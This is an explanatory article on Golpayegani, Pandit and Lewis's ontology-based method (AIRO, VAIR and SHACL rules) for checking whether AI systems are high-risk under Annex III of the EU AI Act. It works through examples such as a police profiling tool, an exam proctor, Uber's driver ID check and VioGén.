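# Delaram Golpayegani's semantic specification of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

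## The EU AI Act's high-risk list and the paper that analysed it

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act is the EU's general law on AI. It sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and "high-risk" systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. Many systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list consists of brief prose descriptions, and a company selling AI software has to work out whether any of them fits its product. *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2023) restates each description using a small set of concepts, so that a person or a program can check a system against the list.

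### Four levels of risk

The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk in *AI Act*, its overview of the law. The highest level consists of practices that the Act bans. The Commission counts nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

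High-risk systems, the next level down, are legal if they meet requirements on risk management, technical documentation and several other matters. Limited-risk systems are subject only to transparency duties. For instance, the provider of an image generator has to mark its output as synthetic. Minimal-risk systems have no duties under this scheme, and the Commission says most AI systems are in the bottom two levels.

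The four-level pyramid is more a teaching aid than a feature of the legal text. In *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, the doctoral thesis that grew out of this work, Golpayegani (2025) notes that the Act explicitly identifies only two categories of AI system, the prohibited and the high-risk. (General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules, which the thesis does not cover.) For most companies, what matters is whether a system is high-risk, because high-risk systems require risk management, extensive paperwork and, for most listed uses, an entry in an EU database, while other permitted systems carry few obligations.

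Most of this burden falls on the provider, whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. The 2023 paper calls the deployer the "user", as the draft Act did at the time, but that term can be confused with the person at the screen.

### Two routes into the high-risk category

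Article 6 of the Act contains the classification rules, and there are two ways in.

One route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026), gives medical devices, toys, vehicles and machinery as examples. An AI component in a product that needs no third-party assessment does not become high-risk this way.

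In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council changed this route through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They rewrote the definition of "safety component", which they thought was so unclear that it risked covering too many systems. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A feature that serves only convenience, performance or user assistance is not a safety function. The regulation also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I, so the AI requirements will apply to manufacturers through the machinery law instead of directly through the AI Act.

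The other route, under Article 6(2), is Annex III. It has eight numbered areas:

1. Biometrics
2. Critical infrastructure
3. Education and vocational training
4. Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment
5. Access to essential private and public services and benefits
6. Law enforcement
7. Migration, asylum and border control
8. Administration of justice and democratic processes

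Golpayegani counts 25 specific uses within the eight areas, and only those are high-risk, not every use of AI in an area. The European Commission's examples include software that scores exams, software that sorts CVs for recruiters, and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan.

Annex I covers AI systems connected to products that are already regulated for safety, while Annex III classifies systems by their intended use. Much the same text classifier might sort job applications or spam, but only sorting job applications would put it on the Annex III list. The uses in Annex III mostly concern fundamental rights, with critical infrastructure as a possible exception, whereas the Annex I laws mostly concern health and safety. Golpayegani warns against treating this as a clean division, and some systems fall under both annexes. If such a system is covered by the main group of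 Annex I laws, the 2026 regulation directs the provider to the product law's assessment procedure.

She also expects less legal uncertainty on the product side, because authorities have long enforced product safety law. The 2023 paper analysed Annex III, which has no such history and is therefore the more useful half of Article 6 to study.

### How much one clause contains

Education has four entries on the list. One of them, point 3(d), covers AI systems intended for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests" within, or in the context of, educational and vocational training institutions at all levels.

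That single phrase in a long list gives a provider at least six things to check: whether the provider intends the system for this use, whether it monitors behaviour, whether that behaviour is prohibited, whether the people monitored are students, whether they are taking a test, and whether a school, college or training institution is involved. If any of these conditions is not met, the clause may no longer apply. For example, if the same camera software monitored job applicants taking a company's aptitude test, they would not be students, and the provider would have to look under employment instead.

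The list has two dozen more entries like this, and they follow no common template. Some depend mainly on who uses the system, others on what it does or whom it affects. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from high-risk status when they pose no significant risk of harm. The Commission can also add, modify and remove listed uses without reopening the whole Act.

### The questions behind the paper

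In their conference slides, Golpayegani and colleagues put the practical problem as three questions:

- What information does one need to decide whether an application of AI is high-risk?
- Who is responsible for making that decision?
- When should the decision be revisited?

Point 3(d) raises the question of what information is needed to classify a system, and Golpayegani and her co-authors spend most of their effort on it. They answer it with five concepts: domain, purpose, capability, user and AI subject (the person the system affects). Responsibility for the classification needs settling because several parties can be involved with a single system. One firm may build a general-purpose model, another may turn it into a product, and a customer may then use that product for a purpose neither firm had in mind. The classification may also need revisiting if somebody modifies the system or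 the Commission modifies the list.

The "semantic specifications" in the paper's subtitle are descriptions of the high-risk uses, built from terms that have fixed definitions and fixed relations to one another. To an ordinary program, the sentence "the college uses camera software to catch cheating" is a string of letters. The semantic version splits it into small statements, each of which joins two things by a named relation: the software has the purpose of detecting cheating, the college is its deployer, and the students are its subjects. Each term points to a published definition, so a program written by somebody else can process the statements in the same way. An ontology is the formal model that specifies which kinds of things and relations a field contains.

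The most direct benefit of describing an AI system in the same terms as the conditions of Annex III is that a program can compare the two and report a match. The three authors put a tool of this kind online, the ADAPT Centre's *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, where a provider fills in a checklist. It carries a disclaimer that it offers guidance, not legal advice, and it does not test for prohibited practices.

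Structured descriptions are also easier to share between organisations. Golpayegani points out that the Act already requires the EU database of high-risk systems to hold its information in machine-readable form. The European Parliament and Council have since allowed bodies that protect fundamental rights to request documentation from market surveillance authorities in a machine-readable format. Upkeep is also easier, because when the Commission amends an entry on the list, whoever maintains the rules can edit the matching rule and recheck old descriptions against it.

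An exact format doesn't make the law itself any clearer. If two lawyers disagree about whether a take-home essay counts as a "test", somebody still has to choose before the program can run, and the output will depend on that choice. Golpayegani writes that the thesis offers a conceptual model of the legal text and does not aim to interpret the law.

### The authors and the first ontology

Delaram Golpayegani, Harshvardhan J. Pandit and Dave Lewis all belonged to ADAPT, a research centre with staff at several Irish universities. The centre's announcement *ADAPT Researchers Accepted into ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency 2023* (May 2023) lists Golpayegani and Lewis, the centre's interim director, at Trinity College Dublin and Pandit at Dublin City University. Lewis supervised Golpayegani's doctorate and Pandit co-supervised it. The work was funded by Science Foundation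 Ireland and by PROTECT, an EU training network of knowledge engineers, technology ethicists and data protection lawyers. The researchers presented the paper in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, a computer science conference that also draws people from law and the social sciences.

Since 2021, Golpayegani has sat as an Irish expert on the European committee that drafts technical standards for the Act. That gave her an early view of the drafts, but it also means she is not a wholly detached observer when the paper argues that audits and investigations need better shared vocabularies.

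In 2022 the same three authors presented a forerunner of the 2023 paper at SEMANTiCS, a conference on semantic technology. It described AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, a small model of AI systems, their uses and their risks. AIRO's concepts came from the Commission's original proposal for the Act and from the ISO 31000 family of international standards on risk management, which supplied a general vocabulary of risk. Golpayegani records that the AIRO paper already contained an analysis of the Annex III uses and the idea of writing the high-risk conditions as rules that a computer can check.

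AIRO by itself mostly provides a structure. It includes the concept of "purpose", for example, but doesn't list specific purposes. *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (2023) added such terms in VAIR, an open vocabulary of AI risks, and reworked the analysis of Annex III around the five concepts. This split between a small core and a separate vocabulary follows the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a similar project for data protection law that Pandit also works on.

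### A law that kept moving

The 2023 paper analyses a draft of the Act, the Council's common position of November 2022. This draft was the third of seven official versions that appeared between April 2021 and July 2024.

| Date | Step in the law | Related work by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission publishes its proposal | Basis for AIRO (2022) |
| November 2022 | Council adopts its common position | Basis for the 2023 paper |
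| June 2023 | Parliament publishes its negotiating position | Paper appears at FAccT |
| July 2024 | Final Act appears in the Official Journal | Basis for the 2025 thesis |
| July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amends the Act | |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems begin | |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for Annex I products begin | |

Some differences between the draft and the final Act are only in naming. The product laws now listed in Annex I were in Annex II of the Council's text, and the "user" became the "deployer". Other changes were substantive. According to Golpayegani, those made to Annex III during the negotiations required significant updates to VAIR and to the computer-checkable rules. She repeated the Annex III analysis on five versions of the Act, including the final text, and found each time that the same five concepts were enough to tell the listed uses apart. The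 method therefore still worked on the final text, at least when its designer applied it. Some of the conditions in the 2023 paper did change, so a provider should not read them as current law.

The start date has moved as well. Golpayegani and colleagues expected the Act to be published in December 2023 and to apply three years after entry into force, or roughly the beginning of 2027. The final Act came out on 12 July 2024 with an earlier deadline of 2 August 2026 for the Annex III duties, which was later postponed. Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

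The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those classed as high-risk through product law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, has the same dates.

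If a provider has lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, it must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Police forces, border agencies and courts account for several of the eight areas, so a good part of Annex III may not fully apply until then.

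## A law-enforcement profiling tool: describing a high-risk use with five questions

The entries in Annex III follow no common template, so Golpayegani and her co-authors needed a shared set of headings for sorting the conditions.

### From 25 clauses to five concepts

Golpayegani went through Annex III by hand, one clause at a time, and marked the words that seemed to make each use high-risk. She describes this first pass as resting on an "intuitive understanding" of the Act. In point 5(a), on public benefits, such words would include the public authority that runs the system, the decision about eligibility and the people who claim the benefit. She then grouped similar markings from different clauses and revised the groups, looking for the smallest set that would still give every clause a description of its own. She ended up with five questions:

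1. In which domain does the system operate?
2. What is the purpose of using it?
3. What capability does it use to achieve that purpose?
4. Who is the deployer?
5. Who is the AI subject?

Neither the Act nor earlier research had arranged the conditions like this, according to Golpayegani.

The ontology's online documentation, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, briefly defines all five concepts. A domain is an area, sector or industry, such as education or law enforcement. The purpose is the end goal, and the capability is what enables the system to reach it. "Deployer" has the same meaning as in the Act, which excludes people who use AI privately. The AI subject is anyone the deployer uses the system on or anyone the system affects, including people who never use it and may not know it exists.

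Purpose and capability are the hardest to tell apart. In Golpayegani's example of a system that identifies people at a distance, remote identification is the purpose and biometric identification is the capability that achieves it. But her table of rules for the final Act lists "remote identification" as a capability. She accepts two descriptions of police lie detectors. Either lie detection is the capability and the purpose can be anything, or detecting lies is the purpose and emotion recognition is the capability. Allowing both is sensible because two providers could easily describe the same lie detector differently.

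The Act's term "intended purpose" is much broader than purpose in this model. It covers the use the provider specifies, together with its context and conditions. In *High-risk AI systems*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur calls it a decisive factor in classification. Golpayegani proposes describing an intended purpose with the five concepts plus the place of use and the data the system processes. For a police tool, the purpose might be just "assessing past criminal behaviour". The intended purpose might add that only trained detectives may run the tool, at a police station, on court records.

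### The police tool in the draft and in the final Act

At the 2023 conference, Golpayegani and colleagues illustrated the method with a system for the police. Its domain is law enforcement, and its purpose is to assess past criminal behaviour. Its capability is behaviour analysis, its user is a law enforcement authority, and its subjects are people suspected of a crime. On their slide, they conclude that the system is "highly likely" to be high-risk under Annex III, point 6(e).

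That was point 6(e) of the Council's draft. In the final Act, the same purpose is in point 6(d), and 6(e) covers profiling people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime, so the slide's reference now leads to a different use. The table compares the police tool with Golpayegani's values for both points in the final Act.

| Concept | The police tool | Point 6(d) accepts | Point 6(e) accepts |
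|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Law enforcement | Law enforcement | Law enforcement |
| Purpose | Assessing past criminal behaviour | Assessing past criminal behaviour, personality traits, or the risk of offending or re-offending | Detecting, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences |
| Capability | Behaviour analysis | Any | Profiling |
| Deployer | Law enforcement authority | Law enforcement authorities, their agents, and EU institutions, agencies, offices and bodies | The same |
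| AI subject | Individuals suspected of a crime | People or groups | People |

One accepted value is enough for a row to match, but all five rows have to match. The police tool matches 6(d) on every row. It fails to match 6(e) on the purpose row and appears to fail on the capability row too.

The capability is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Point 6(e) takes its definition of profiling from an EU directive on police data. That definition covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their behaviour, so a lawyer might well conclude that this tool profiles people. A program that compares terms will identify it as profiling only if the vocabulary lists behaviour analysis as a kind of profiling, or if the provider enters "profiling" as the capability. The choice of term also matters outside 6(e), because a listed system that profiles people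 cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption.

That exemption is one reason to say "highly likely" instead of "certain". AIRO's documentation is an unreliable guide to the exemption because it still describes exceptions from earlier drafts of the Act, including one for small providers that score credit for their own use. The same page also has a diagram based on the final Act.

### Changing one answer at a time

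The next table starts from the police tool and changes a single value in each row, again using Golpayegani's rules for the final Act.

| New value | Does 6(d) still match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Domain: employment | No | Only law enforcement counts |
| Purpose: discovering crime patterns | No | Not an accepted purpose |
| Capability: biometric identification | Yes | Any capability will do, and point 1(a) on biometrics now matches too |
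| Deployer: a security firm working for itself | No | Not a police body or its agent |
| Deployer: a contractor working for the police | Yes | Counts as an agent |
| AI subject: a gang | Yes | Groups count |
| AI subject: a company | No | Neither a person nor a group of people |

A use that doesn't match one clause on the list may still match another. Suppose a police force runs the same software on people applying to become officers. The domain is now employment, so 6(d) no longer applies. But an honest provider would also change the purpose to evaluating job candidates, and the use would then match point 4(a) on recruitment.

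The purpose row is more worrying. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed software that searches large datasets for unknown patterns of crime as high-risk, but the final Act does not. If a provider enters "discovering crime patterns" as the purpose, no law enforcement rule matches. If the provider instead enters "detecting criminal offences" for the same software, and the software profiles people, rule 6(e) matches. Both descriptions could be true, and the provider has an obvious interest in choosing the first.

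Some changes could move the tool from high-risk to banned. If its purpose becomes predicting who will commit a crime, it still matches 6(d), so the ADAPT Centre's checklist still gives the answer "high-risk". But Article 5 bans such predictions about individuals when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. The checklist does not test for bans, so a provider of police software has to rule them out first.

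In Golpayegani's rules, capability makes a difference for only seven of the 25 uses, mostly those involving biometrics, lie detection or profiling, while the deployer matters for 15 and purpose for almost all. Many of the purposes are very specific. For example, "monitoring prohibited behaviour during test" contains most of the clause on exams. No two of the 25 uses share the same domain, purpose and capability, so those three concepts are enough to tell them apart. The deployer and the AI subject are still useful because they exclude uses that the Act does not list, such as the security firm's.

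### The rule as a program holds it

Written with AIRO's relations and VAIR's terms, a description of the police tool could look like this:

```
ex:PoliceTool a airo:AISystem ;
    airo:isAppliedWithinDomain [ a vair:LawEnforcement ] ;
    airo:hasPurpose            [ a vair:AssessingPastCriminalBehaviour ] ;
    airo:hasCapability         [ a vair:BehaviourAnalysis ] ;
    airo:isDeployedBy          [ a vair:LawEnforcementAuthority ] ;
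    airo:hasAISubject          [ a vair:NaturalPerson ] .
```

The "a" means "is a", so the third line means that the tool has a purpose, which is a case of assessing past criminal behaviour. The prefix before each colon shows which vocabulary defines the term.

Golpayegani wrote the legal conditions in SHACL, a language for checking structured data. People normally use it to find mistakes, such as a customer record without a postcode. She chose it over several other rule languages because it is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommendation, always returns a yes or no, and lets the rules' author attach an explanation to each result.

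SHACL produces a detailed report only when data breaks a rule, but the systems of interest here are those that meet the conditions for being high-risk. Golpayegani therefore wrote every rule as a negative. The rule for 6(e) amounts to "this system does *not* have all five of the following features". A police profiling system has all five, so it breaks the rule, and the program reports a failure with a message that cites Annex III, point 6(e) and summarises the clause. A provider can look up the clause and dispute the match, which would be much harder if the report gave only the label "high-risk".

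She tested each rule on two invented descriptions, one that should trigger it and one that should not. This is a reasonable check for coding errors, but it leaves plenty of room for trouble with less tidy descriptions. The 6(e) rule that the thesis prints has two weaknesses of this sort, both of which follow from how SHACL works:

- The condition on purpose has to hold for every purpose in the description. If a provider truthfully adds an unlisted one, such as training new officers, the condition fails and the program no longer reports a match.
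- A missing answer cannot break a condition, so the program treats the condition as met. A description with no answers at all would come out as high-risk.

Standard SHACL features can fix both problems, and neither arises when each question has exactly one answer. But fuller descriptions often give several answers to a question. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample description of an exam-monitoring tool, and that description lists three purposes and two kinds of AI subject.

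Users of the web checklist, *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, don't see any of this code. They pick values for the five concepts from lists of VAIR terms. The software turns the answers into a structured description, runs the SHACL rules on it and returns a verdict with a short report. The checklist is free and requires no personal information, and anyone can inspect or adapt the source code. Golpayegani acknowledges the main caveat, that the result depends on a correct description of the system. A drop-down list doesn't help a provider determine whether its software "profiles" people, for example.

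### What VAIR contains

The lists in the checklist are only as good as VAIR, the vocabulary behind them. VAIR's terms come mainly from the Act, the international standard on AI terminology (ISO/IEC 22989) and a classification by AI Watch, a European Commission research service. Its size has barely changed since the conference. The counts on the 2023 slides add up to 409 terms, and the thesis and the 2026 article both give 402.

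| Type of term | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | 114 | 118 |
| Domains | 13 | 11 |
| Capabilities | 30 | 32 |
| Techniques | 19 | 17 |
| Components | 34 | 23 |
| Risk sources | 43 | 44 |
| Impacts | 12 | 5 |
| Risk controls | 18 | 20 |
| Stakeholders | 40 | 34 |
| All terms, including types not shown | 409 | 402 |

Purposes are by far the largest group. They form a hierarchy in which assessing the risk of re-offending is a kind of individual risk assessment, which is a kind of assessment. A rule written for a broad term can therefore also match the narrower terms below it. Golpayegani and colleagues deliberately kept some purposes that no longer correspond to anything in Annex III, to make the vocabulary more comprehensive. "Discovering crime patterns" appears to be one of them.

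Many of the definitions add little to the legal text. In the vocabulary's online documentation, *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis define law enforcement as "activities related to enforcing the law", and assessing past criminal behaviour as assessing the past criminal behaviour of people or groups. These definitions are fine for a program, which only needs a stable label, but they won't help a company that sells fraud detection to a tax office work out whether that counts as law enforcement.

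Golpayegani checked that VAIR has every term the Annex III rules require, but she did not assess its completeness for anything else. The risk terms are particularly sparse, with only four consequences and five impacts. She attributes this to a lack of information in her sources and to how much AI risks depend on context.

### Five versions of the Act

The five concepts were enough for all five versions of the Act that Golpayegani analysed. She used this drafting history as a substitute for future amendments to Annex III, which nobody can test yet. She identified the concepts in the Commission's proposal and then tried them on the Council's position, Parliament's position, the corrected text of April 2024 and the final Act. The values changed repeatedly, as the police example did when it moved from 6(e) to 6(d). (The 2026 article counts seven versions because it includes two more that the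 team followed while developing the ontologies. It does not list the amending regulation of July 2026 among them.)

Golpayegani wrote full sets of SHACL rules for both the Council's draft and the final Act, which is decent evidence that the rules are easy to maintain. The Commission could write rules for a proposed amendment to find out which existing systems it would affect.

It is much weaker evidence that five concepts are the right number. Golpayegani judged this herself, and her standard, that the uses should be "sufficiently differentiated", has no threshold. In describing the validation, she mentions discussions with her supervisors and comparisons with official documents and legal scholarship, but not a second person annotating the clauses independently, which would have shown how far two careful readers agree. The five texts are also closely related. The last two are nearly identical,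 and all derive from the proposal in which she found the concepts.

A more basic problem is that the test is very hard to fail. An analyst can always add another purpose to VAIR and make it as long as necessary. For critical infrastructure, one purpose is "serving safety function in management of the supply of gas". If a new draft of the Act adds a condition, the analyst can usually include it in a purpose and still have five concepts. To her credit, Golpayegani reports that the same five concepts were not enough for the Act's banned practices or for the two product safety laws she examined.

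Few outside checks have tested whether the Annex III rules classify systems correctly. Experts at the Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed her analysis of the documentation requirements, not these rules. Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs tried the five concepts with AI practitioners and compliance experts, but as headings for an impact assessment report. Their work shows that the questions are useful for describing a system. In the 2026 article, the team concedes that it evaluated the ontologies on a limited set of illustrative examples. A stronger test would be to have several lawyers independently describe the same real products, then compare the results with regulators' decisions, though there will be few of those before the Annex III duties begin.

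### Adoption into the Data Privacy Vocabulary

AIRO and VAIR have had one further review, by the W3C community group that maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary. Golpayegani and her colleagues noticed that their ontologies overlapped with the vocabulary on concepts such as data, and asked whether it should cover AI as well as data protection. The group, founded in 2019, agreed to widen its scope. It created extensions for AI and for the AI Act, and added concepts to its existing extensions on technology and risk. According to the 2026 article, this was the first time the group had taken in a major outside resource.

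Members had to accept each concept by consensus, so adoption tests whether the terms make sense to other specialists. The test is not fully independent, because Golpayegani is the sole named author of the AI Act extension, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (Golpayegani, 2026), and edits it with Pandit. The extension is a community group report from February 2026, not a W3C standard.

The group can maintain the vocabulary after the doctoral project ends, because it has regular releases and a public process for corrections. A company can also use one vocabulary for both data protection and AI. For the police tool, though, the extension can so far only record the outcome, with one label for systems that are high-risk under Annex III and another for those that are not. A program would need concepts for the criteria to get from the description to the label, and these are still listed as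 future work.

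## Exam monitoring, driver checks, violence risk scores and smart toys: unclear and missing criteria

In her 2025 thesis, Golpayegani used AIRO and VAIR to describe three systems in detail: an invented exam monitor called Proctify, Uber's identity check for its drivers, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to score the risk of repeated domestic violence. She considers all three likely to be high-risk and chose them partly for that reason, because she wanted to show that the vocabulary could describe realistic systems. Although she was not looking for borderline cases, two of the three are borderline in some respect.

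We can now compare them with an outside opinion, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Article 6 required the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, according to a consultation response from CCBE (2025), which represents Europe's bars and law societies. The Commission missed that date and published a draft on 19 May 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *A Look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act Guidelines*. It took comments until 23 July, according to the e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and the adopted version may differ from the draft, but they are still the best available guide to how regulators might read Annex III.

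### Proctify and the four exemptions

Proctify monitors a student through a webcam during an online exam. It extracts the student's head pose, gaze direction and facial landmarks, which a model uses to detect suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen or leaving the room. If the model detects any, Proctify alerts an instructor, who might contact the student. Golpayegani wrote the description of Proctify with researchers from the Commission's Joint Research Centre who had worked on facial analysis systems.

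Exam monitoring clearly fits point 3(d), and the Commission lists very similar products as high-risk. In the draft, the Commission interprets "tests" as supervised assessments that count towards a grade, so software that checks homework or take-home essays for plagiarism is outside 3(d).

The instructor's involvement does not affect the match because, in the Commission's view, human oversight cannot change what a system is for. Oversight can only help a provider argue for the Article 6(3) exemption, which has four alternative grounds.

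| Ground for exemption | An example from the draft | Does Proctify qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | No, it judges behaviour |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the wording of a finished promotion report | No, nobody has assessed the student yet |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | No, it watches students, not examiners |
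| (d) A preparatory task for an assessment | Pointing a benefits officer to the relevant law | No, its alert is an evaluation of one student |

Even if Proctify met one of these grounds, it probably would not be exempt, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. Merely sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but judging from a video whether someone is cheating very likely is.

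So far the draft and the five concepts agree, but one of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with the rest. A human proctor notices a student repeatedly looking away and asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses the student's data and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating, citing unusual keystrokes or mouse movements. The Commission would exempt this system under ground (b). Yet the system evaluates a student's behaviour from personal data, which looks like profiling, and a proctor asking for confirmation has hardly completed the assessment.

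This system and Proctify could even run the same model. Their domain, purpose, capability, deployer and AI subject could all be identical, so the paper's rules would classify both the same way. The only difference is whether a human became suspicious first, and none of the five concepts covers that.

### An identity check that can end a contract

Uber's Real-Time ID Check uses facial recognition to check that the driver is the registered account holder. As Golpayegani describes it, if the system failed to recognise a driver twice in a row, the driver lost their contract, driver licence and vehicle licence. There were several reports of the system failing to recognise drivers, particularly those from ethnic minorities, and of unfair dismissals as a result.

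Describing the system by its function, verifying identity, would probably keep it off the list, because point 1(a) on biometrics excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Golpayegani instead describes it by its effect, deciding who may continue working, and places it under point 4(b), on decisions affecting the terms of work-related relationships. Both descriptions are accurate, as with the crime-pattern software, and the provider again has a reason to prefer the first.

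The European Commission favours Golpayegani's reading. It judges "decisions" by their substance, so point 4(b) also applies when a manager formally decides but relies heavily on the system's output. It treats permanently suspending someone's platform account as termination, and long or frequent suspensions may count too. One of its high-risk examples is a tutoring platform that automatically suspends tutors for a month if their score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and later deactivates their accounts.

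In discussing the monitoring and evaluation of workers, the Commission excludes systems that serve purely medical or safety purposes. Uber might invoke this exclusion on the grounds that the check protects passengers, but it probably would not help a system that ends contracts, which falls under a separate part of point 4(b).

Judging by the other examples in the draft, a lot depends on what happens after a failed check. The Commission would exempt a tool that verifies exam candidates' identity, even by facial recognition, because a human proctor decides what to do about a mismatch. It would also exempt a tool that checks whether job applicants belong to the bar and leaves any problems to HR or legal staff. Uber would have had a decent case for ground (a) if its system had done no more than refer mismatches to an employee who properly investigated them.

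The five concepts can't easily express this. A check that refers mismatches to staff and one that ends contracts might have the same purpose (identity verification), capability (facial recognition), deployer (the company) and subjects (the drivers). To show the difference, the provider would have to include what happens after a mismatch in the purpose, and nothing in the checklist prompts it to.

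### VioGén and the problem of matching twice

VioGén estimates how likely a perpetrator of gender violence is to assault the same victim again. Spanish police use its score to decide whether the victim should get protection. The score depends on a questionnaire that victims answer when they file a report, and Golpayegani notes that ambiguous questions and poor timing could have led to inaccurate predictions. Officers could raise the score, but they usually trusted it despite warning signs.

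Golpayegani finds that VioGén fits point 6(a), on assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. She adds that it can also fall under point 5(a), on eligibility for essential public assistance, because police protection is a form of assistance.

The match with 6(a) is straightforward, but 5(a) is debatable. The European Commission describes essential assistance as benefits and services that people need to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living. Its examples are healthcare, social security and social services, and it doesn't mention police protection. However, the list is only illustrative, and the Commission says that the people concerned typically depend on the service and are vulnerable in relation to the authority, which fairly describes somebody asking the police to keep a violent partner away.

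Legally, one match is enough to make the system high-risk. But the overlap could still make the program give the wrong answer if the rules for 5(a) and 6(a), like the rule for 6(e), fail when a provider lists extra purposes. A provider that listed either "assessing the risk of victimisation" or "evaluating eligibility for protection" would get the correct answer, but one that listed both would get no match, because each rule would reject the other's purpose.

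It is also unclear whether VioGén counts as an AI system under the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system qualifies. VioGén applies statistical models to questionnaire answers, so its lawyers would want to check the definition before turning to Annex III. The five questions are based on the assumption that the product is an AI system.

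### Toys, medical devices and banned practices

Golpayegani also tested the concepts on the product route into the high-risk category. She examined only two of the product laws in Annex I, those on toys and medical devices, because a full analysis would have required specialist knowledge she did not have. For both laws she needed an additional concept, "modality", meaning the form in which an AI system reaches the market.

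The toy safety directive applies to products intended for play by children under 14. Purpose and AI subject are enough to express that. But the AI Act also distinguishes an AI system that is itself a toy, as a talking doll might be, from one that is only a safety component of a toy. Modality captures this difference, and for medical devices it also separates software from implants, instruments and reagents.

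Even with modality, these descriptions cover only one of the two conditions in Article 6(1). The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which Golpayegani leaves for further analysis. The definition of "safety component" has been narrower since July 2026, so a provider that chooses this label has to check that it still applies. Golpayegani calls the evidence on Annex I inconclusive.

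For the practices that Article 5 bans, she needed eight concepts:

| Rules | Concepts that Golpayegani uses |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses | Domain, purpose, capability, deployer, AI subject |
| Toys | Purpose, AI subject, modality |
| Medical devices | Domain, purpose, AI subject, modality |
| Banned practices | Domain, purpose, capability, AI subject, data, locality, consequence, impact |

The deployer is left out because it does not affect whether a practice is banned. Locality is the kind of place where someone uses the system, such as a publicly accessible space. A consequence is an immediate negative effect, and an impact is the resulting harm to people or society. In the ban on manipulative techniques, for example, the consequence is that someone can no longer make an informed decision, and the impact is the significant harm that follows.

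The same ban refers to distorting people's behaviour, which could be a system's aim or a side effect. Golpayegani treats it as a consequence because a provider is very unlikely to declare it as a purpose. This is sensible, and there is a good argument for doing the same in Annex III. If the checklist included consequences, Uber would have to say what happens to a driver who fails the check.

Her analysis covers the eight bans in the 2024 Act but not the one added since. Liberties (2025), a civil liberties organisation, asked the Commission to clarify that high-risk status does not weaken the bans on certain biometric systems. The Commission confirms in the draft's employment chapter that if a system falls under both a ban and Annex III, the ban prevails.

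### Why a match means only "likely"

Golpayegani writes that a system meeting one of the Annex III conditions is "likely" to be high-risk. The abstract of the 2023 paper by Golpayegani and colleagues similarly describes helping to identify "potential" high-risk uses. This caution is justified because Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and the five concepts do not measure how likely or severe a harm would be. Two exam-monitoring systems could have identical descriptions even if one wrongly accused one student in ten and the other one in ten thousand.

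AIRO can record the likelihood and severity of a risk, but only as part of a system's risk documentation. The classification rules do not use them. Golpayegani also left severity out of her analysis of the bans because there were no thresholds for what counts as significant harm.

A checklist could cover the exemption by asking about the risk directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has an online compliance checker that asks users whether their system poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But this leaves the provider to answer the hardest question, and the provider would benefit from answering "no".

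The European Commission's reading of the exemption makes severity much less important. According to the draft, risk is not assessed beyond the four grounds. A system that meets one of them and does not profile people may be exempt even if some risk remains, while a system that meets none stays high-risk however accurate it is.

If that reading holds, the rules need information about how the system contributes to a decision more than they need a severity score. This includes whether its output evaluates a particular person, whether a human has already completed an assessment, and what happens to the person afterwards. These questions would still require judgement, but they are more concrete than whether the risk is significant, and VAIR could include terms for the answers.

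### General-purpose assistants

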